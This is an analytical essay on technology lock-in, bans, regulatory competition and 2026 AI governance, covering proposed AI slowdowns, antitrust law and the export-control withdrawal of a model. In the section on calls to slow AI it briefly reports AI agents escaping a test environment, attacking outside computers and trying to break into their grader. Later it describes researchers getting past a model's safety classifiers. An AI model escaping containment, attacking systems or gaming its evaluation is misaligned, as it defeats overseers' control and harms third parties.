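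Britain's experience does not fit this account well. It built 26 gas-cooled reactors of its first type, and in the mid-1960s it produced more nuclear electricity than the United States. Its second type went badly. One station, Dungeness B, was begun in 1965 and generated no power until 1983, and in 1987 the government approved a light-water plant at Sizewell. So a large national lead did not lock gas cooling in. Perhaps light water was better, or perhaps international experience by then mattered more than national experience. Canada kept its heavy-water reactors and exported some. Cowan's claim that early choices shaped the market is well supported, but the suggestion that another design would have done better is much less certain, because no other design was built and operated as much as light water.

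### Doubts about lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices often persist, but they doubt that this does much harm. Sometimes the alternatives were equally good, and sometimes the choice turned out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a market failure only when people could have known that another option was better and had a feasible way to get it, and they think such cases require very restrictive assumptions.

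Their main reason is that somebody can usually profit by correcting the mistake. In the worked example, if one company owned design A after the 30-person ban, it would have to pay the first newcomer just over 1 to choose A, the second just over 0.9, and so on. A would catch up after ten newcomers, at a total cost of only a little more than 5.5, so this kind of lock-in would not last long. But if the ban had covered 100 newcomers, B would be worth 18 and the company would have to subsidise 80 people at a total cost of about 324. The cost rises roughly with the square of the gap, so an owner may never be able to afford to undo the effect of a long ban.

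Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that buyers look ahead. If everyone expects a large market and knows which design will be better in it, they can all choose that design from the start. But Arthur found that foresight can make lock-in worse, since people may adopt whichever technology they expect to win.

Some famous examples of lock-in have not held up well. The QWERTY keyboard supposedly survives even though a rival layout by August Dvorak is much faster. In a 1990 article, Liebowitz and Margolis reported that Dvorak may have been involved in the best-known test favouring his layout, and that a later government test found no advantage in retraining typists. Video recorders show more clearly that an early lead can be lost. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS used a larger cassette, and in summer 1977 RCA began selling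 a VHS machine that could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis report that VHS was outselling Betamax within months. A law that kept VHS out of American shops for those two years would presumably have delayed its success without changing the final outcome.

These objections do less to weaken the idea that a ban can change the outcome. The usual remedy is for a design's owner to pay people to adopt it, but the owner can't legally do that during a ban, when it would be cheapest. A ban can also permanently determine which of two equally good designs people use. Liebowitz and Margolis wouldn't consider that inefficient, but the outcome would still be different.

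### The American ban on supersonic flight

In 1964 the US government subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months to find out whether people would get used to them. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 per cent during the trial. In March 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, by 215 votes to 204 in the House and 51 to 46 in the Senate (American Heritage, *Why America Has No Concorde*). Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States.

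The Anglo-French Concorde could still cross oceans at twice the speed of sound, and it carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. But only British Airways and Air France operated it regularly. Both airlines were state-owned when it entered service, and they had fourteen of the aircraft between them.

The American ban was probably not the main cause of Concorde's failure. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy it in January 1973, about two months before the FAA issued its final rule. The agency had proposed the ban in 1970, though, so the airlines may have already taken it into account. Concorde's range was also a problem. Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat* reported that Qantas executives doubted a full aircraft could fly the 3,939 miles from Sydney to Singapore. Fuel prices then soared. Above all, the ban never applied over the open ocean, and nobody built a successor for those routes either.

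The ban on supersonic flight over land may have had a larger effect by preventing other supersonic aircraft from being built. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* argues that supersonic travel would naturally have begun with small business jets, which are easier to make quiet and whose buyers pay extra to save time. About 75 per cent of the miles that business jets fly are over land, so the ban removed most of the reason to buy a supersonic one. Boom has an interest in this argument because it is developing a supersonic airliner, but the argument fits Arthur's model. Arthur gave supersonic aircraft as an example of a technology that improved quickly once people were flying it. Fourteen Concordes provided very little flying experience compared with the thousands of ordinary jets in service.

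The form of the rule also mattered because it limited speed, not noise, so manufacturers gained nothing over land by making supersonic aircraft quieter. The FAA's reason in 1973 was that researchers could not say what level of boom people would accept. The X-59, which NASA built to help answer that question, first flew in October 2025. It has since reached 1.53 times the speed of sound and makes a thump of about 75 decibels. However, The News International's *NASA's X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida* lists the flights over communities, which will test the public's reaction, as still to come.

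An executive order of June 2025 gave the FAA 180 days to take steps to repeal its 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land (DLA Piper, 2026). The agency issued its proposal about a year after the order. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026) would allow supersonic flight if the boom raises air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 2. Pilots could meet the limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound, so that the atmosphere bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. The company Boom did this with a test aircraft in February 2025. The ban stays in force until the FAA adopts a final rule, and the agency also has to set noise limits for take-off and landing.

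If the ban only caused a delay, something like the cancelled airliner should eventually appear. Boeing had planned for that airliner to carry more than 200 passengers at Mach 2.7. Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 64 to 80 at Mach 1.7, and it has not flown. The chief executive of United Airlines, a prospective customer, does not believe it will be ready in 2029 as Boom intends (Spider's Web's *Concorde nie doczeka się duchowego następcy. Będzie turbina dla centrów danych* (2026)). According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again*, no established manufacturer would build its engine, so Boom is developing one itself. These are mostly problems of engineering and money, which repealing the ban won't solve. This history is therefore weak evidence for lock-in, though it shows that ending a ban need not bring the technology back quickly.

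### Changing the order of arrival

A delay can matter even if it doesn't change which technologies eventually arrive. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. This can shorten the time people live with a danger before they have a defence against it.

Suppose that a new technology carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until somebody develops a defence, and no risk afterwards. If the defence comes ten years after the danger, the total risk is

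1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 per cent.

In this example, if a law delays the dangerous technology by eight years while work on the defence continues, people are exposed for two years instead of ten and the risk falls from 18 per cent to about 4 per cent, even though both technologies still arrive. But if the law slows research in general and delays the defence by eight years as well, people are still exposed for ten years and the risk stays at 18 per cent.

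Drago gives computer security as an example where either order seems possible, since tools for attack don't have to come before tools for defence. He also points out that a long time passed between the first coal-fired factories and the worst damage to the climate, which gave people time to develop renewable energy. He fears that AI will leave less time. Ordinary people can pay for tools that help them work only while they have earnings, so if machines replace enough workers before those tools are developed, the market for them may disappear.

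Separating dangerous research from protective research is often hard. A laboratory that wants a vaccine against a new virus may have to grow the virus. Bostrom describes a similar problem, technology coupling, in which work on one technology makes another arrive sooner. For example, scientists trying to copy a human brain in software might learn enough to build a less predictable kind of AI before they finish the copy. People also learn to make some technologies safe mainly by using them, as Korzekwa argued about nuclear reactors.

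### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is useful only if something relevant improves during it faster than the danger grows. The improvement could be in a rival design, a defence, or an inspection system that makes a later agreement enforceable. The supersonic ban gave the authorities half a century to find out how much noise people would tolerate, but they made slow progress. Advances in related fields can also cancel the benefit of a delay. If a ban stops companies from training large AI models but chips keep getting cheaper, the first models after the ban could be far more powerful than their predecessors, leaving people less time to adapt to each advance. A shorter delay with a definite programme of work may therefore do more good than a longer one without one.

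During a delay, people go without whatever the technology would have provided. Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation would bring medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people now living, so delaying it would be a serious mistake. If they are right about the cures, people who would otherwise have lived will die during a delay.

Suppose that a technology would save 100,000 lives a year, and that a three-year delay would reduce the chance of a disaster killing 100 million people. The delay costs 300,000 lives. Counting only lives, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than

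300,000/100,000,000 = 0.3 percentage points.

Barnett and colleagues would say that the reduction is close to zero because the outcome is already fixed. That premise is disputed, and even a fixed list of technologies would not establish it, since the risk in the earlier example depended on their order. The harder problem is that nobody can measure a change of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of something that has never happened. The people who would have been cured without the delay, however, are already ill, and some of them can name the treatment they are waiting for.

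## Competition between countries with different rules

When a government holds back a technology, firms can move abroad, investors can send their money elsewhere, and a neighbour with looser rules may grow richer or better armed. Economists use the term regulatory competition for rivalry between jurisdictions whose rules attract or repel firms, talent and capital. This competition subjects laws to selection, because legislatures tend to drop rules that drive business away and copy rules that seem to work in neighbouring jurisdictions. If Barnett and colleagues are right that those who abstain from a technology quickly fall behind, the least restrictive laws should eventually prevail.

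### Where firms go when rules differ

Sometimes business goes to the countries with the laxest laws. A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country, wherever it sails, and governments have competed for registrations by offering low taxes and few conditions. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40 per cent of the world's tonnage. In other cases a country keeps its strict rule and the firms leave, as the gene-editing companies that considered Honduras and the Emirates were preparing to do.

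Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in 1995, because other places had copied California's limits on car exhaust. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar Brussels effect in 2012, in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide because the European market is too large to give up.

Vogel's explanation is partly political. German carmakers had already learned to fit catalytic converters for American buyers, so strict European limits would hurt them less than their French and Italian rivals, and Germany pressed the European Community to adopt them. Bradford's explanation depends more on cost. A company that has to meet the European rule anyway may find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than to make two. She expects this only if the market is large, the regulator can enforce its rules, the customers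 can't move away, and the product is hard to make in separate versions.

Suppose a firm sells $1 billion of goods a year and makes $200 million in profit. A strict rule in one market adds a cost equal to 4 per cent of the sales it covers. The firm can sell the strict version everywhere, make two versions, or leave the strict market and lose the profit it makes there.

| Strict market's share of sales | Cost of running a second version | Profit with strict version everywhere | Profit with two versions | Profit after leaving |
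| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $50 million | **$160 million** | $140 million | $150 million |
| 25% | $10 million | $160 million | **$180 million** | $150 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $160 million | $146 million | **$180 million** |

The strict rule spreads only in the top row, where the market is large and making a second version of the product is expensive. European carmakers belonged in the middle row while they fitted catalytic converters only to cars sold in America.

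Apple has followed one EU law worldwide and another only inside the EU. The first required new phones to charge through a standard socket from the end of 2024, and Apple changed the iPhone everywhere in 2023. The second made Apple let iPhone users install apps from rival stores, and at first Apple allowed this only in the EU, since software is easy to vary by country. An AI company can also vary a chatbot's filters by country, but it can hardly afford to train a separate model for each. Companies are therefore more likely to apply a rule about training worldwide than a rule about what users see.

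The effect of a rule also depends on whether it applies where a firm is based or where it sells. Shipowners could escape strict rules by registering their ships in another country, because the rules depended on the country of registration. Since 1982 a group of mostly European countries has coordinated inspections of foreign ships in its ports and detained unsafe ones, wherever they are registered, which reduces the advantage of a lax registry.

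Fear of regulatory competition can weaken laws even if no firm moves. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, observes that states outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. Enthusiasts in Brussels had hoped that the EU's AI law would spread as its data protection law had.

### How foreign rivals change a government's choice

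Most countries adopt technologies that someone else invented, and the industries that stand to lose usually lobby against them. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that governments resist this lobbying more when they fear other states. Their formal model includes a government, firms that want to keep a technology out, consumers who want it, and a possible dispute with a foreign power.

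Suppose that keeping railways out is worth 10 to landowners and canal companies, while railways are worth 7 to everyone else. A government that weighs only these interests blocks railways. Now suppose that losing a confrontation with another state would be 100 worse than winning, and that railways would raise the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If the chance of a confrontation is 10 per cent, this adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 to the value of railways, for a total of 9, and the government still blocks them. If the chance is 30 per cent, it adds 6, for a total of 13, and the government allows them.

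To test the idea, Milner and Solstad collected data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured competition between states by how evenly power was spread. Each state's power is its average share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. With *n* states holding shares π₁ to πₙ, concentration is

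√[(Σπᵢ² − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*)],

which is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. Over the period it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technologies faster when power was less concentrated among them. A one standard deviation fall in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with use per person growing by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26. Over twenty years, use would triple at the faster rate and reach 2.3 times its starting level at the slower one. The estimate controls for wars, civil wars, how democratic each country was, and how far it was from places that already used the technology. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a confrontation, the effect grew by about 20 per cent, as their theory predicts.

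The main comparison has 82,567 observations, but the evidence is weaker than that number implies because all countries share the same value for world concentration in a given year. There are only 188 of these yearly values, and they change slowly. Much of the result depends on a few long swings, some of them around the world wars. In a simpler comparison of yearly world averages, concentration alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the pace of adoption, but its estimated effect shrinks by more than a third when the comparison also accounts for the spread of democracy.

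Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because steel and energy use depend on technology. Milner and Solstad repeated the analysis without those two measures and got similar results. They also found that past changes in concentration help predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. This supports their account, but an earlier change in something else could have produced the same pattern.

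In Sweden, politicians gave reasons for their decisions about railways. Parliament had refused to fund them for more than a quarter of a century, and private schemes had failed too. Opponents warned that trains might spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to pay for main lines, although the fighting was more than a thousand miles away. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

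This evidence partly supports both theses. The law mattered, because Swedish policy kept railways out for decades, but foreign rivalry then changed that policy. Milner and Solstad add that concentrated power can make restraint easier, because a few strong states can agree to keep a technology to themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

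### Guilds and the next town

Rivalry between cities had a similar effect on craft guilds, the associations that controlled many trades in European towns. Skilled craftsmen in both England and China fought machines that threatened their earnings. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, argue that the strength of competition between the guilds' towns, rather than the size of a country's market, explains why England industrialised so long before China.

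A guild in a town with 100 weavers might ban a machine that would leave work for only 60. If its customers cannot buy elsewhere, all 100 weavers keep their jobs. But if the next town adopts the machine and sells cheaper cloth, the guild loses customers. Once more than 40 per cent of them switch, the ban destroys more jobs than the machine would have. Better roads and canals make switching easier, so guilds in well-connected towns have less reason to resist the machine.

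The ribbon loom, which wove many ribbons at once, met this kind of opposition in the seventeenth century. Several German cities restricted it, and in 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned it. Basel, a Swiss city beyond his authority, had let a merchant introduce the loom in the late 1660s despite complaints from local craftsmen. The city became one of Europe's main producers of silk ribbon.

Desmet and colleagues support their theory with historical evidence on guilds and a model that reproduces the dates at which England and China industrialised. Two countries are a small sample, and they also differed in many other ways, including coal, wages and colonies. The mechanism is more plausible than the claim that it explains the whole gap between them. The mechanism also applies only if the neighbour's product can reach the guild's customers, so a town could still keep out the machine if it was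 able to block foreign cloth.

### Strict rules that help a country compete

Competition between states favours countries whose rules, taken together, make them richer or stronger. Some restrictions do that, so competition doesn't have to favour the laxest law. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technologies faster as they became more democratic, even though democracies place many limits on what governments and companies may do.

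Navigating AI Risks' 2023 newsletter article *Regulate or Compete?* gives an example from credit cards. Early card companies made customers pay for fraudulent purchases. In 1974 the US Congress limited how much cardholders could owe for such purchases, which made people more willing to use the cards. The payment networks could no longer pass these losses on to customers, so they developed better ways to detect fraud, including one of the first commercial uses of neural networks. The article also attributes the Fukushima accident, which devastated Japan's nuclear industry, to lax enforcement of safety rules. Kahn (2026) made a similar argument about AI in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* After the investor David Sacks likened proposed rules to America's vehicle-licensing offices, Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

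Industries that rules helped are easy to find by looking at the ones that survived. But French rules that take effect when a firm reaches 50 employees seem to have reduced invention, and nobody has shown that helpful rules outnumber harmful ones. Even a helpful rule may bring its benefits only after a rival has overtaken the country that adopted it.

How long a country can stay ahead of a rival depends on the size of its lead and how much its rules slow it down. Suppose it is six months ahead and adopts rules that slow its progress by 10 per cent. If the rival keeps its old pace, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year and lasts five years. If the rules halve the country's speed, the lead lasts one year. The rival may also slow down, though, if much of its progress comes from copying the leader.

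The rival country may also have strict rules. Navigating AI Risks points out that China's 2021 crackdown on its technology companies cut their market value by about $1 trillion, and that the government went on to regulate recommendation algorithms the next year. China's leaders evidently valued political control enough to accept a large commercial cost, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivalry with America forces them to drop every restriction.

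### The call to slow AI

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a public statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They wanted the US government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research.

An accident that month strengthened their case. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

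On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, but the other two require agreement from other companies and governments. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety research.

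OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

The promise about evaluators spread from one company to another without a law, much as strict product standards spread between countries. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic has to keep building more capable AI to stay in front, which pushes its rivals to race on capability as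 well. Accepting evaluators also sets a company back less than slowing down does. OpenAI paused some training on its own after the July incident, but stopping to fix a failure sets a company back much less than holding back for a year while rivals carry on.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Suppose each of four AI companies earns 100. A company that slows down alone loses 40, because its customers leave for faster rivals. If all four slow down together, each loses only 5. American antitrust law lets any company slow down alone but may forbid all four from doing so together.

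The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explain, courts condemn some agreements between competitors regardless of their effects, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They judge other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. An agreement to release better models more slowly could count as a restriction of output. The firm thinks that companies would face less legal risk if they paid for safety research together but set their timetables separately.

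Good intentions may not make a restriction on competition legal. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions.

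Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that includes xAI, in a federal court in California. They claim the companies agreed to slow down, which made paid subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Much of their evidence is the executives' own public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, and a few friendly replies on one day may not prove an agreement.

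Even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from agreeing to be careful, because a small chance of very large damages can still be a large expected sanction. If a jury decided that slower progress had reduced the value of 50 million subscriptions by $1 a month each for a year, the loss would be $600 million, and antitrust law would triple the damages to $1.8 billion.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, was wary of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption, since both could protect them from newcomers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also accused the leading companies of trying to shape the rules. Law360's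 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the idea in October.

Others think the companies don't need a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks without one. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) sets out ways to cooperate under existing law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a way to organise safety talks without a waiver. These positions are partly about different kinds of cooperation. Regulators already accept that companies may warn each other about security threats, but a joint limit on how fast they improve their products is much harder to defend.

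The distrust is reasonable, because an exemption that lets four companies agree to six more months of testing could also let them agree to hold back a cheaper model, and outsiders would struggle to tell which they had done. A waiver from the federal agencies would also have limited value. Private customers could still sue unless Congress changed the law, and the European Commission enforces its own ban on agreements between competitors.

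Antitrust law therefore preserves some of the pressure that safety rules are meant to reduce, but only while the companies act privately. If Congress required every developer to slow down, none would lose customers to a faster American rival, and obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to such lobbying. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but considers this a reason for public regulation rather than for trusting the company that is winning the race. Amodei's November essay moved toward public regulation by outlining legislation, including speed limits on self-improving AI.

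According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei himself insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports keeping advanced chips from China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

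### What governments and companies have promised

None of the main agreements or talks of 2026 legally requires any government or company to slow down. On 29 September six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign. Signatories promise internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which gives them an official setting for some of the conversations that worried Amodei's lawyers, but not an antitrust exemption. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not enforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating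 ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

The United States and China have talked about cooperating on AI but have put less in writing. In May, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (Salvador, 2026, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*). In September the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but wouldn't restrict what either country builds. After the two leaders met again in November, Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

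The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is more specific. Its signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The two countries that matter most, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the largest American developers.

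The Manchester Compact is still a proposal and does not yet require anything of anyone. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would seek agreement on it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. According to his office's announcement, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

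Earlier plans of this kind fell well short of their aims. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts how British and American campaigners failed to put aviation and atomic energy under international control in the first half of the twentieth century, though governments later accepted more modest oversight of both. Waiting for international agreement can also delay domestic laws. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated AI bill that a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

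## AI services that law removed, changed or left alone

While governments discussed these plans, existing laws were already affecting which AI products people could use. Most people use AI through hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. The provider can switch off a hosted model for everyone at once, so an authority that can compel the provider can affect every user. This makes hosted products easy to restrict by law, although several that shrank or disappeared were also in commercial trouble.

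### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. On 9 June it released two newer versions built on one underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

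Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of those safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or take the model down. Just after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

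The letter did not bar American users, but they lost access too. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so the ban also covered foreign customers there and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government gave several reasons. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the warning, and a source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the warning.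 A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had supplied no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

Trust between the government and Anthropic was already low. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to the earlier Mythos model, and the administration approved it. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

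On 26 June the government let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. An older, weaker model answers those requests instead.

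Customers wanted the product and a government order removed it within hours, so law was clearly the cause. The order delayed the product by less than three weeks and led to a modest change in its design. Even a short delay matters in this market. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the suspension took up about an eighth of the five months between the two releases.

### Whether the order made anyone safer

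Anthropic tested whether the technique had given people anything new. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

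Anthropic attributes this to how it sets its classifiers. They block dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and a wide margin of requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure does little damage. Anthropic says the technique only got requests in that margin past the classifiers. But Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities.

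Both accounts come from interested parties. The settlement fits Anthropic's version somewhat better, because the government restored the model after a fix aimed at one technique. That fix would hardly have been enough if all the safeguards had failed. But officials had asked for a fix from the start, so they could say the order achieved its purpose.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies a policy disagreement beneath the factual one. One policy is to restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary could already do, and the other is to restrict any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's tests are a strong defence under the first policy but irrelevant under the second. The first spares companies pointless costs, since withdrawing one model achieves little if nine others can do the same job. The case for the second is that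 nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Hoefer adds that the second is easier to administer, because officials needn't know what every other model can do, and governments may drift towards it for that reason alone.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing Anthropic. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals don't care about export laws and that such controls would only leave the United States behind. Others accepted that governments should be able to stop a dangerous release but disliked how the US government had acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because officials acted after the launch and without any agreed threshold for danger.

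The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export law's power over emerging technologies, a power that an expert told Reuters the department had never used. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export law is written for items that cross a border, whereas a hosted model stays on American servers and sends only its answers abroad. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI considered the letter "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied anyway, negotiated, and got its product back long before a court would have issued a final ruling.

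A shared way of grading such bypasses might have prevented the clash. According to a source in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the government and the industry had not agreed on how severe a bypass must be to cause alarm. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily people can find it.

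Foreign customers may remember the episode for longer than American ones. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that buyers abroad would hesitate to commit to American AI if the US government could switch it off. That risk gives some of them a reason to prefer models they can download and keep.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

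Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to restrict a model without being ordered to. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI offered the model only to selected partners. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and that Sam Altman had told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

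The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, then examined the model, and OpenAI launched it for everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disagreed and told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted."

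The official was relying on an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It also states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model.

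The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that licensing exists in practice. Its author, Adam Conner, argues that the treatment of Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer, so a company that "volunteers" has little real choice. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but didn't publish it. Conner fears that a president could use secret rules to favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a powerful model. He wants Congress instead to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

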